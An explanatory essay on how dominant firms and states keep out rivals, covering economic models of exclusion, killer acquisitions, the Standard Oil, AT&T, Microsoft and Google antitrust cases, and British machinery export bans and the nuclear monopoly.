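Bork's argument assumes that a retailer who refuses to sign an exclusive contract can still buy from a competitor. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, point out that the competitor may need many customers to survive. In a market of 100 customers where an entrant needs 15, an incumbent that signs up 86 leaves too few for the entrant. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, since there will be no entrant to buy from, so the incumbent may have to pay almost nothing for signatures. But if every customer expects the others to refuse, they all refuse and the entrant comes in.

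The incumbent can improve its chances by approaching customers one at a time. Suppose it needs 90 signatures out of 100, earns 10 from each customer if it keeps the entrant out, and must pay 14 to any customer whose refusal would let the entrant in. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260 to protect a profit of 1,000. But once 70 have signed, the incumbent would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures it needs, because the 30 remaining customers are worth 300 to it. The next ten customers know this, so they see no point in holding out and sign for nothing. Rasmusen and colleagues work backwards in the same way to show that even the first customers will sign for nothing.

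In *Naked Exclusion: An Experimental Study of Contracts with Externalities*, Landeo and Spier found that exclusive contracts were less effective at keeping out rivals when buyers could communicate before deciding, even though nothing they said was binding. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in a reply also titled *Naked Exclusion*, agree with Bork that excluding rivals by contract is normally too expensive and is profitable only under limited conditions.

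Google's contracts with phone makers and browser developers differ from both models because the companies that signed were distributors, not the advertisers who paid for searches. A distributor can accept money for exclusivity without bearing much of the harm, which weakens Bork's objection, though Google still had to pay heavily for the contracts.

### Buying a rival to stop its project

Suppose a start-up must spend another 30 to finish a product that will earn it 35, for a profit of 5. The product would cut the incumbent's earnings from 100 to 35, so the incumbent would pay up to 65 to keep it off the market. If the incumbent buys the start-up, the new product would mostly replace earnings it already has, which is known as Arrow's replacement effect. If selling both products would raise its earnings only from 100 to 110, it won't spend 30 to finish the new one. Any purchase price between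 5 and 65 leaves both companies better off, but customers never get the product.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such cases in the pharmaceutical industry. According to Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions*, they followed more than 35,000 American drug projects over 21 years. They found that a buyer was less likely to continue developing a drug if it overlapped with the buyer's existing products, particularly if the buyer faced little competition or its own patents had a long time left to run.

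In slides from 2020, Cunningham and colleagues report that the development rate of acquired overlapping projects fell by 23.4 per cent. They estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of pharmaceutical acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were "killer acquisitions", made solely to end a project and prevent future competition. They also tested innocent explanations. They found that buyers were not just delaying the projects or using the technology in similar drugs, and did not seem to want the staff, most of whom left. These tests make a strong case that some buyers suppressed competition, but the estimate is based on differences in development rates and doesn't identify which buyers did so.

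American companies must notify the authorities of acquisitions above a certain value. In slides on an earlier version of their study, Cunningham and colleagues reported that only 1.79 per cent of drugs reached the market when the deal was just below this threshold, against 9.09 per cent when it was just above. This suggests that some buyers kept deals small to avoid scrutiny. The comparison may rest on very few drugs, though, since a single launch among 56 projects would give 1.79 per cent.

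Software companies may not shut down the same share of the start-ups they buy as drug companies do. Drug developers leave records of their patents and clinical trials, so researchers can see whether a project stopped. A software company may close an app but move its code and engineers into another product. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets*, a paper on dominant firms and innovation, lists Android and YouTube, which Google bought, and Instagram, which Facebook bought. All three grew enormously under their new owners. But a product that thrives after an acquisition might have been more useful to the public as an independent competitor, so counting discontinued products would miss some of the harm. AI acquisitions are hard to assess for the same reasons.

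### The case against worrying about exclusion

Many of these practices have legitimate business reasons. A manufacturer may not want to train a retailer's staff if they will use the training to sell a rival's goods, and a petrol company may worry that a station will sell inferior fuel under its name. An exclusive contract solves both problems. Ramseyer and colleagues also compare exclusive dealing to a law firm's promise not to work for both sides in a lawsuit. Acquisitions can be useful too. A large drug company may be better at running trials than the start-up it buys. Investors may also fund a start-up only because they expect someone to buy it, so a ban on such purchases could reduce the number of start-ups.

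Bork thought that courts should allow exclusive contracts because no case had shown them to harm competition. Yet he approved of the ruling against the *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on the local radio station. The station held a scarce government licence, so the newspaper could have expected little further competition if it had bankrupted the station and obtained the licence. This exception shows that Bork's rule depends on new rivals being able to enter.

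The threat of entry may discipline a monopolist. William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in 1982 as the theory of contestable markets. Suppose a ferryman's costs are $2 a passenger but he charges $3. Someone from the next town could bring a boat over, charge $2.80, and leave with the profit as soon as the ferryman cut his fare. To prevent this, the ferryman charges $2 from the start. The threat works only if the newcomer can win customers before the ferryman reacts and can leave without losing money. The threat of a second bridge would not discipline the owner of the first in this way, because the builder couldn't move the new bridge elsewhere if tolls fell. The theory therefore gives the least reason to expect low prices in industries with large sunk costs.

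Exclusion also costs more when several start-ups threaten the incumbent at once, each with its own way into the market. Each will sell for 35, what it could earn as the incumbent's only competitor. If none sells, they all enter, and each additional firm lowers profits further.

| Start-ups | Incumbent's profit if all enter | Cost of buying them all | Incumbent's profit after buying them all |
|---|---|---|---|
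| 1 | 35 | 35 | 65 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 105 | −5 |

The incumbent should buy one or two start-ups but give up on buying them when there are three. A product standard or a set of exclusive contracts, however, can keep out any number of entrants at once, so an incumbent with many potential rivals has more reason to use one of these than to keep buying companies.

### The conditions under which exclusion pays

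The incumbent gains more from exclusion than the rival gains from entry only if entry would reduce their combined profits. This is likely if they would compete for the same customers. If the rival would mostly serve new customers, an incumbent earning 100 might still earn 80 after entry, while the rival earns 60. Exclusion would then be worth only 20 to the incumbent, too little to buy the rival out.

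The value of an exclusionary action depends on how much it reduces the chance of entry. If exclusion is worth 65, a contract that cuts the chance of entry from 80 to 20 per cent is worth 39, or 60 per cent of 65. If other entrants are waiting and the chance falls only to 70 per cent, the contract is worth 6.5. Exclusion is profitable if this value exceeds the cost of the action, including expected legal penalties. It is most likely to be profitable when there are few potential entrants, they need to be large to survive, they depend on something the incumbent can control, and customers or competitors bear most of the cost of keeping them out.

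## How did earlier technology monopolies keep rivals out, and what opened their markets?

Standard Oil, AT&T, Microsoft and Google each controlled something that rivals needed to reach customers. American courts have found all four liable for unlawfully excluding competitors, although Google is appealing.

| Firm | What it controlled | What it did to rivals | How long it dominated | What weakened it |
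|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Most oil refining, and much of the transport that refiners needed | Bought them, and got railways to charge them more | About 1880 to 1911 | New oil fields and competitors, then a break-up |
| AT&T | Local telephone lines | Withheld patents and refused to connect their equipment or calls | About 1920 to 1984 | Microwave radio and regulators' rulings, then a break-up |
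| Microsoft | Windows, the software on most personal computers | Kept a rival browser off new computers | Early 1990s to about 2010 | The web and smartphones |
| Google | The default position for search on most phones and browsers | Paid distributors not to preload them | At least 2009 to the present | Possibly AI chatbots |

The dates are approximate, because dominance usually fades slowly. Windows still runs most desktop computers, for example, but many people now do on a phone what they once did on a PC.

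### How Standard Oil used the railways

During the 1870s, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil increased its share of American oil refining from about a tenth to about nine-tenths. Its main product was kerosene for lamps. Refineries were fairly cheap to build, so high profits should have attracted new ones. But refiners also had to get their oil to the cities and ports of the east coast, and only a few railways could carry it there.

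Railways gave Standard Oil discounts, or rebates, from 1868. Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* adds that in some later years they also paid it "drawbacks" on oil that its competitors shipped. If the standard rate were $1 a barrel and the rebate 30 cents, Standard Oil would pay 70 cents while an independent refiner paid the full dollar. With a 20-cent drawback as well, the railway would give Standard Oil 20 cents of that dollar. Large, regular shipments cost less per barrel to carry, which could justify a rebate. A drawback is harder to justify this way, because Standard Oil did nothing to make its competitors' oil cheaper to carry.

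Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railways favoured Standard Oil because it policed their cartel. The railways wanted to keep oil rates high, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. Suppose two railways agree to carry 50 barrels each, and one wins 10 from the other by offering independent refiners a discount. Standard Oil can then move 10 of its own barrels from that railway to the other, so that both carry 50 again and the discount wins no extra business. Standard Oil could do this only if it shipped enough oil to offset any cheating, so the railways helped it grow. They charged other refiners more, which deterred new refiners and helped Standard Oil buy existing ones.

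Granitz and Klein conclude that Standard Oil lost its power over prices whenever the railway cartel broke down. On their account, the company's power came from transport rather than refining.

McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, examined the trial record from the case against Standard Oil and concluded that the company had not systematically used price wars to win or keep its monopoly. He argued that buying competitors was cheaper than bankrupting them, because somebody else could buy a bankrupt competitor's refinery for very little and reopen it. If Standard Oil bought the refinery instead, it could avoid the losses of a price war and share the monopoly profits with the seller from the first day. His conclusion contradicted the more famous account, in which Rockefeller ruined his competitors by selling below cost. The journalist Ida Tarbell had written that he cut prices deliberately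 and persistently and that "in the long run he always won". For decades, lawyers also read the Supreme Court's 1911 ruling against Standard Oil as a ruling against predatory pricing, even though the court never defined a predatory price.

McGee's argument is stronger against frequent price wars than occasional ones. If Standard Oil had ruined one refiner in public, others might have sold out cheaply without a fight, and few price wars would appear in the record. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* also objects that predatory pricing is profitable only if the predator can later raise its prices without attracting new entrants. Standard Oil may have been able to do so, because new refiners would have faced the higher railway rates. But those rates also made price wars less necessary. McGee's explanation of why Standard Oil would rather buy its competitors than fight them fits with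 Granitz and Klein's explanation of why so many were willing to sell.

In 1879, independent producers finished a pipeline across the Allegheny Mountains, which threatened to make the railways unnecessary for moving oil. Standard Oil responded by building its own pipelines, and soon controlled most of the country's oil pipelines. But it could not control where people found oil, and discoveries in Texas from 1901 gave rise to Gulf and Texaco. Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, when the Supreme Court upheld its break-up into 34 companies. Its shareholders received shares in all 34, so the new companies at first had little reason to compete with one another.

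### AT&T and the local telephone line

AT&T's first monopoly rested on Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents. After they expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 they ran about half of the country's telephones. AT&T refused to connect many of them to its long-distance lines, so their customers could not call most other cities. It also bought many of them. In 1913 it promised the government that it would connect the remaining independents and limit its purchases, but it already had the only national network. Regulators came to treat the telephone as a service that one company could supply more cheaply than several.

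By 1956, AT&T's local and long-distance companies controlled 98 per cent of long-distance facilities and 85 per cent of local ones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the telephone companies bought all their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 per cent of the country's telecommunications equipment. Western Electric's designs came from Bell Labs, the research company in this "Bell System", whose scientists invented the transistor.

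In 1949 the government sued AT&T for monopolising the equipment market, complaining that it bought only from itself and used patents against competitors, for instance by refusing to license vacuum tubes to the telegraph industry. In 1934, regulators had found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225. The gap may reflect Bell Labs' basic research rather than hoarding. Bell Labs worked in fields as distant as metallurgy and physiology, and much of what it found was of no use to a telephone company.

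The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Department of Defense, which considered AT&T vital to national defence, lobbied hard against this. The government and AT&T settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a binding agreement that a court approves. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

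### What free access to Bell's patents achieved

The 1956 decree immediately made 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents free to license, without breaking up the company that owned them. This makes it unusually good evidence on compulsory licensing, because courts often order licensing and a break-up together, and then nobody can tell which one had the effect.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies. New patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so they counted citations to measure follow-on innovation. Before 1956, both groups were cited at about the same rate. Bell's patents were then cited more often until about 1961, roughly when they expired, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021). The free licences probably caused this difference, since it began when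 the patents became free and ended when they expired.

In their 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations from other companies rose by 17 per cent over the first five years, or about 1,000 extra citations. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. They estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but not by enough to cancel out the gain elsewhere.

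The whole increase in innovation came from outside telecommunications. About 58 per cent of the patents had their main use in other industries, where Bell did not compete. The other 42 per cent related to telecommunications, the subject of the lawsuit, where the authors found no increase.

Their explanation is that a patent licence was not enough to reach customers. An inventor could now legally copy Bell's best telephone, but the local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't quite prove it. For example, some telecommunications firms may already have had licences, in which case free ones would have changed less for them. But AT&T had also held off competitors by refusing to connect them after the original telephone patents expired in the 1890s, so refusing connections seems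 to have kept rivals out both times.

The decree greatly helped the semiconductor industry, which barely existed at the time. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, believed that the lawsuit allowed independent semiconductor companies "to really get started". Bell Labs licensed the transistor widely, and some of its scientists left to develop the technology elsewhere. One of them, William Shockley, started a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. AT&T could not shut these companies out because they did not sell to telephone users.

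Compulsory licensing can also discourage invention, since a firm that expects to give its patents away has less reason to pay for research. The Bell case provides little evidence on this danger because the decree applied to a single company whose profits regulators already limited.

### Opening the telephone network

In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, allowed customers to use the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to the telephone network. AT&T then required anyone attaching outside equipment to rent a protective device from it. The commission did not fully remove this requirement until the late 1970s, after which other companies could sell telephones, answering machines and modems directly to the public.

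The long-distance market opened in a similar way. Microwave radio let MCI, a start-up, carry calls between cities without laying cable, but it still needed AT&T's local lines to reach the telephones at each end. AT&T had a strong incentive to make those connections late, expensive or inferior. *Exclusion and Antitrust* cites a 1983 case in which a court found AT&T liable for raising the costs of companies trying to enter the long-distance market.

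The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time it got a break-up. From 1 January 1984, seven independent regional companies owned the local lines, while AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The regional companies had to offer every long-distance carrier equal connections. They no longer had a long-distance business to protect, so they had little reason to favour AT&T over MCI. AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to roughly half by the mid-1990s.

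The break-up left each regional company with a monopoly on local calls, and it was not permanent. In 2005 one of the regional companies bought AT&T and took its name, and another bought MCI soon afterwards. But by then long-distance companies had competed for consumers for two decades, and mobile phones had given people another way to make local calls.

### Why a browser threatened Windows

A program written for one operating system will not normally run on another. In the 1990s more than 90 per cent of personal computers ran Windows, so developers wrote their programs for Windows first, and customers bought Windows because it had the most programs. A rival's operating system, even a better one, would have started with few programs, so few customers would have bought it and developers would have had little reason to write for it.

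Netscape's Navigator browser offered a way around this. It ran on Windows, Apple's computers and several other systems. If developers could write programs that ran inside the browser, with the help of the Java programming language, those programs would work on any computer that had Navigator. Customers could then choose an operating system on its price and quality. Navigator was nowhere near replacing Windows, but Microsoft saw that it might eventually threaten Windows and set out to make its own browser, Internet Explorer, the standard.

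In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its monopoly. It condemned the following conduct:

- Microsoft's licences stopped computer makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon or promoting another browser when a customer first turned on the machine.
- Microsoft mixed the browser's code into Windows and gave users no normal way to remove it.
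- It gave internet providers such as AOL valuable promotion in Windows if they kept nearly all of their subscribers on Internet Explorer.
- It threatened to stop developing its Office programs for Apple's computers unless Apple made Internet Explorer the default.
- It misled Java developers into writing programs that worked only on Windows, and pressed the chipmaker Intel to stop helping to improve Java.

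The court did not object to Microsoft giving away Internet Explorer or designing a faster version of Java that was incompatible with the original. Both hurt competitors, but they also gave customers something better or cheaper.

A lower court had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. The appeals court upheld the finding of liability but reversed the break-up, according to an article from the California Lawyers Association. In 2002, another judge approved a settlement that let computer makers promote other browsers and made Microsoft disclose how programs communicate with Windows. The settlement came too late to help Netscape, which AOL had bought in 1999. By 2002, about nine in ten people who browsed the web used Internet Explorer.

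The settlement may still have done some good. In its early years, Google reached most of its users through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have tried to steer them to its own search engine, but it had just lost a major antitrust case and had reason to be careful. Nobody knows what it would have done otherwise, though, and it later lost ground mainly because phones did not run Windows.

### Google's payments and the 2025 remedies

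Google pays to be the default search engine because many people never change the default. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the payments are usually a share of the advertising revenue from the resulting searches. In 2021 they were nearly four times all of Google's other search-specific costs combined. The contracts covered about half of American searches, and another 20 per cent came through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves, which left about 30 per cent open to competitors.

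In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta banned Google's exclusive contracts but doubted that the ban would be enough, because Google would keep the quality, data and revenue it had partly gained through them (Mehta, 2025, *United States v. Google LLC*). An Apple executive testified that Apple would still choose Google as the best option for its customers. In one week's sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing, so Microsoft had far less data for improving Bing.

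Mehta therefore ordered Google to share some of its data, including parts of its web index and records of users' clicks, with qualified competitors. Google must also license its search results and advertisements to them while they build their own systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) notes that these licences last five years and that a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year.

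Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because he was not convinced that Google owed enough of its dominance to illegal conduct. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, provided the agreements do not require exclusivity and last no more than a year. Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticises the decision for largely allowing the conduct at the centre of the case to continue.

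Suppose the default position on a phone is worth $100 to Google and $60 to a competitor, whose weaker results drive some users back to Google. Google can win the position every year by paying a little more than $60. If access to Google's data raises the position's value to the competitor to $90, Google must pay a little more than $90. The phone maker earns more, but its customers still get Google. Banning Google's payments has drawbacks too, as Mehta pointed out. The phone maker might keep Google as the default and receive nothing, which would save Google about $60. Or it might switch to the competitor, which could offer much less than $60 because it would no longer have to outbid Google.

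The remedies also cover AI products, because Mehta saw chatbots as a potential threat to Google's search engine and did not want Google to extend its dominance to them. Google may not stop a distributor from carrying a competitor's AI product, or require distributors to preload its Gemini chatbot to license its app store. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), Mehta limited the AI coverage to products with a principal function of using public information to answer questions on a wide range of topics. AI companies can also qualify for Google's data and results, and Mehta named OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as one firm that should easily renew its eligibility each year.

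Google had still not finished preparing to share its data and results by 30 October 2026, nearly a year after the final judgment. Mehta expressed concern about the delay at a hearing that day (Koenig 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the technical committee that oversees the remedies said AI companies could receive Google's results in a way that blocks "grounding" (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Grounding means giving search results to an AI model so it can base its answers on them. An AI company that could display Google's results but not use them for grounding would gain much less.

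The appeals court could still change this. Google wants it to overturn the ruling, while the federal government and the states want it to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The court will hear the case in January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

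### Do access remedies work if the incumbent keeps another bottleneck?

AT&T's history suggests that giving rivals access does little in the incumbent's own market if the incumbent can still keep them from customers. Telephone makers got free use of AT&T's patents in 1956, but this did not help them because AT&T could still refuse to connect their telephones. After 1984, MCI benefited from equal connections to local lines because the owners of those lines no longer gained by obstructing it.

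The remedies imposed on Google fall between the two. Competitors get some of the data they need, and Google can no longer pay distributors to exclude them, which is more than telephone makers got in 1956. But Google still owns Chrome and can still outbid everyone for default placement. A conventional search engine may therefore improve a good deal but still win few users. An AI company that already reaches people through its own app needs default placement less, so it could gain more from the data, much as semiconductor companies gained more from Bell's patents than telephone makers did.

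### Law, new technology or failure to adapt?

New technology helped to weaken Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft only where they could neither take it over nor shut it out. Pipelines could replace railways for moving oil, but Standard Oil built its own. Microwave radio let MCI carry long-distance calls without cables, but MCI still depended on AT&T's local lines. Smartphones hurt Microsoft more because they did not need Windows.

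Legal action mattered most in opening AT&T's market. MCI needed microwave radio because it could not afford its own cables, but it would have had very few customers without the right to connect to AT&T's network. The case that legal action opened the market is weaker for Standard Oil, which had lost much of its market before the break-up, and for Microsoft, whose settlement came after Netscape's defeat. There is little evidence that other court-ordered break-ups of American monopolies raised output or lowered prices.

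Courts are also slow. AT&T was broken up ten years after the government sued it in 1974. Competitors were still waiting for the data six years after the government sued Google in 2020. But a lawsuit may change an incumbent's behaviour before any verdict, as it possibly did with Microsoft.

Microsoft is the best example of an incumbent that failed to adapt. It sold phone software years before Apple released the iPhone in 2007, but it was slow to redesign that software for touchscreens and never caught up. Mehta says that "missing" the mobile revolution also hurt Microsoft in search. AT&T is a poor example because the 1956 decree barred it from selling computers. Standard Oil, by contrast, adapted very well to pipelines. This explanation is suspect in general, because any firm that loses its lead can look complacent afterwards.

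It is too early to say whether Google will adapt to AI. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because people were asking chatbots instead. But Google's American searches have risen by 1.5 to 2 per cent since it put AI-written answers at the top of its results. The lawsuit against Google began to restrict its contracts while the new competitors were still growing, so it may matter more to them than the Microsoft lawsuit did to Microsoft's rivals.

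New technology therefore seems to be the most common reason dominance ends, but the law can determine whether anyone can use it against the incumbent. This is a judgement based on the histories of only three monopolies that have clearly declined, not a measured pattern.

### What famous monopolies cannot show

These four firms are famous because they dominated for a long time and then ended up in court, so they are a misleading sample for judging how often exclusion succeeds. If 100 firms tried to exclude their rivals and 90 failed within two years, historians would write mostly about the other ten. Their readers would think that exclusion nearly always works, even though it worked for only 10 per cent of the firms that tried it.

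The sample could also mislead in the opposite direction, because it would miss firms that excluded rivals so early or so quietly that nobody sued. All four cases come from the United States, where the government can sue a dominant firm and sometimes win. A monopolist whose government owns it or depends on it might last much longer.

To estimate how often excluding rivals works, researchers would have to list firms before knowing what became of them. For example, they could take every company with more than 70 per cent of a market in 1950, record which ones tried to exclude rivals, and compare how long each group lasted. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to this by following thousands of drug projects, including those that never reached the market. Even a complete list of firms would omit rivals that never started because they expected to be shut out.

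## How long have states kept a decisive technology from other states?

No court can make a state share its technology with a foreign rival, the way a court could order AT&T to license its patents. Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial machines, and the people who could build them, from leaving the country. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although more than 30 have explored getting them.

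A state can try to delay a rival's access to a technology or deny it altogether. Dominance is harder to achieve, because the leader has to turn its temporary monopoly into an advantage that outlasts it. Suppose someone owns a town's only bridge. The owner can delay a rival builder by sawing through the new pilings, or deny the builder entry by buying the only other firm stretch of bank. To become dominant, the owner would have to spend the tolls on something that keeps its value after a second bridge opens, such as most of the town's land.

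### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Parliament banned the export of stocking-knitting machines in the 1690s. It extended the restrictions to workers in 1719, after the financier John Law recruited 200 to 300 people to work in France. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) shows from the records of the Board of Trade, which helped coordinate the British bans, that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time.

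Under a British Act of 1719, anyone who enticed a metalworker, wool worker or clockmaker abroad faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home within six months forfeited his property in Britain and was legally treated as a foreigner. An Act of 1750 raised the recruiter's penalty to £500 per worker and a year in prison, and banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. Between 1774 and 1786, Parliament extended the ban to machinery for the cotton, iron and steel industries, including parts, models and plans.

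Enforcement relied on informers and customs officers. If someone swore that an artisan was preparing to leave, a magistrate could make him give security that he would appear in court, and jail him if he refused. Customs officers kept half the proceeds from any wool or silk tools they seized. These measures worried French recruiters, but an official at a busy port could not reliably tell a skilled spinner from a farm labourer. The historian John Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800. Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 having memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery, and soon had a working copy running in Rhode Island.

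Machines were easier to recognise than skilled workers but not much easier to stop. Exporters sent them out in pieces, none of which was clearly illegal by itself. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, one witness claimed that he could export Edinburgh Castle this way. If officers seized a few parts, the owner could often buy them back cheaply, because hardly anyone else wanted them, and ship them again. The French government helped the smugglers by charging 35 per cent duty on machinery that had left Britain legally but readily admitting a machine if the importer swore it was smuggled, as the MP Joseph Hume complained in an 1825 debate recorded in Hansard.

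In 1824 a parliamentary committee concluded that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop determined artisans from leaving Britain. According to Hansard, it also found that many stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they returned. The ban on emigration was therefore helping foreign manufacturers keep the workers they had recruited. Parliament repealed it that June but kept the ban on exporting machinery, because textile manufacturers feared foreign competition.

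For the next 18 years, the Board of Trade decided which exports to license, and it refused only about 10 per cent of the 2,098 applications it received. Britain also let the people who could build the machines leave, and it failed to stop smuggling.

William Gladstone, then President of the Board of Trade, moved to end the ban in 1843. His speech in Hansard includes an estimate of what it still achieved:

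1. A foreign manufacturer paid 20 to 30 per cent more for a good Belgian machine than a British manufacturer paid for a British one.
2. If Britain lifted the ban, the foreigner would still pay 10 per cent for carriage and 10 to 15 per cent in import duty, so he would save at most 5 to 10 per cent.
3. Machinery accounted for about 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so the ban raised his costs by only a quarter to a half of one per cent.

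Gladstone wanted the ban to look pointless, and his estimate applies only to its last years. Before Belgium had its own machine makers, he said, foreigners had to rely on smuggled machines and paid 50 per cent more for them than the British did. If machinery made up the same share of the value of the goods then as in those last years, the ban raised foreigners' costs by 2.5 per cent. That could matter in a trade with thin margins, but it would not keep out a determined competitor.

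The ban also created a competitor in Belgium, whose machine exports averaged £146,000 a year in the five years before the debate, up from £69,000 in 1834. The Earl of Stanhope, who opposed repeal, said the government was contradicting itself by claiming both that the ban stopped nothing and that ending it would bring British machine makers many more orders. But both claims could be true, because foreign mills could still get machines under the ban by ordering them from Belgium instead of Britain. Stanhope and the MP Charles Hindley suggested requiring machine makers to report what they built and who bought it. This might have worked better than searching ships, but Parliament lifted the ban instead.

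Britain's lead outlasted the bans by decades, so the bans can't have been the main reason for it. A better explanation is that foreigners found the technology hard to use even when they could get it. Much of it depended on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice that can't be fully written down. The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud hired Welsh puddlers, who stirred molten iron to purify it, and complained constantly about their cost. He kept them because Frenchmen who took up the work in their twenties wasted more fuel and iron, though he expected the Frenchmen's children to do as well as the Welsh.

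*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) studies the late nineteenth century, when Britain no longer restricted machinery exports. It finds that countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge in their own language shifted towards the industries that could benefit from the new technology. Regions without that access did not, even though they could legally buy the machines.

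### The American monopoly on the bomb

The United States tried to keep the atomic bomb to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new government commission ownership of all fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that powers a bomb, and of the plants that made it. The Act also restricted information about bombs and how to make them, no matter who had discovered it, and allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed it on to harm the United States. It cut off even Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

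American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly on the atomic bomb would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, expected a lead of three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as 20 years, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. The United States and Britain had been quietly buying up uranium from the Belgian Congo and elsewhere. But the Soviets found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Europe they occupied, and tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test.

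Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it the design of the plutonium bomb, and without him the American monopoly would probably have lasted five or six years instead of four. The Soviet Union also had good physicists of its own, who learned the most important secret, that a bomb would work, from the bombing of Hiroshima.

The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would control the dangerous stages of nuclear production and inspect the rest, and no country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union objected that it could not reconcile inspection with its national security, according to Time magazine.

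The question of who had to act first was as much of an obstacle as inspection. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, but the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own programme first. If the arrangement collapsed, the Americans would still know how to build a bomb and the Soviets might not. The Soviet counter-proposal was to ban and destroy all bombs first, but then the Americans would have had to trust that nobody was secretly building one. Neither side could make a promise the other had reason to believe, just as nobody could credibly promise to compensate the emperor of Austria once he had lost his throne.

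*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. That may be true, but it is easy to support a scheme that nobody expects to pass. The negotiations were effectively over before the Soviet test, and the United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952.

### How most countries came to do without the bomb

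In 1963, President Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Britain, France and the Soviet Union already had them, and China followed in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, allows only states that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep one. All other members promise not to get one. In return, according to a contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) forum, the nuclear states promised to move credibly towards disarmament and to help with civilian nuclear power.

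The treaty is one part of a larger system. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that members do not divert material from power stations to bombs. Supplier countries organised to agree on what not to sell after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States also protects allies such as Japan and Germany, so they have less need for their own weapons. Some countries have also faced threats. In the 1970s, American officials told South Korea that buying a French plant for extracting plutonium would put its alliance with the United States at risk, and South Korea gave up the purchase.

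*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that the two superpowers acted partly as a cartel. Each had seen that proliferation made its own allies harder to control. France, for example, withdrew from NATO's military command six years after its first nuclear test, and the Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb shortly before the two became enemies. The superpowers had to cooperate to stop the spread, because a country under pressure from only one of them could have turned to the other for help.

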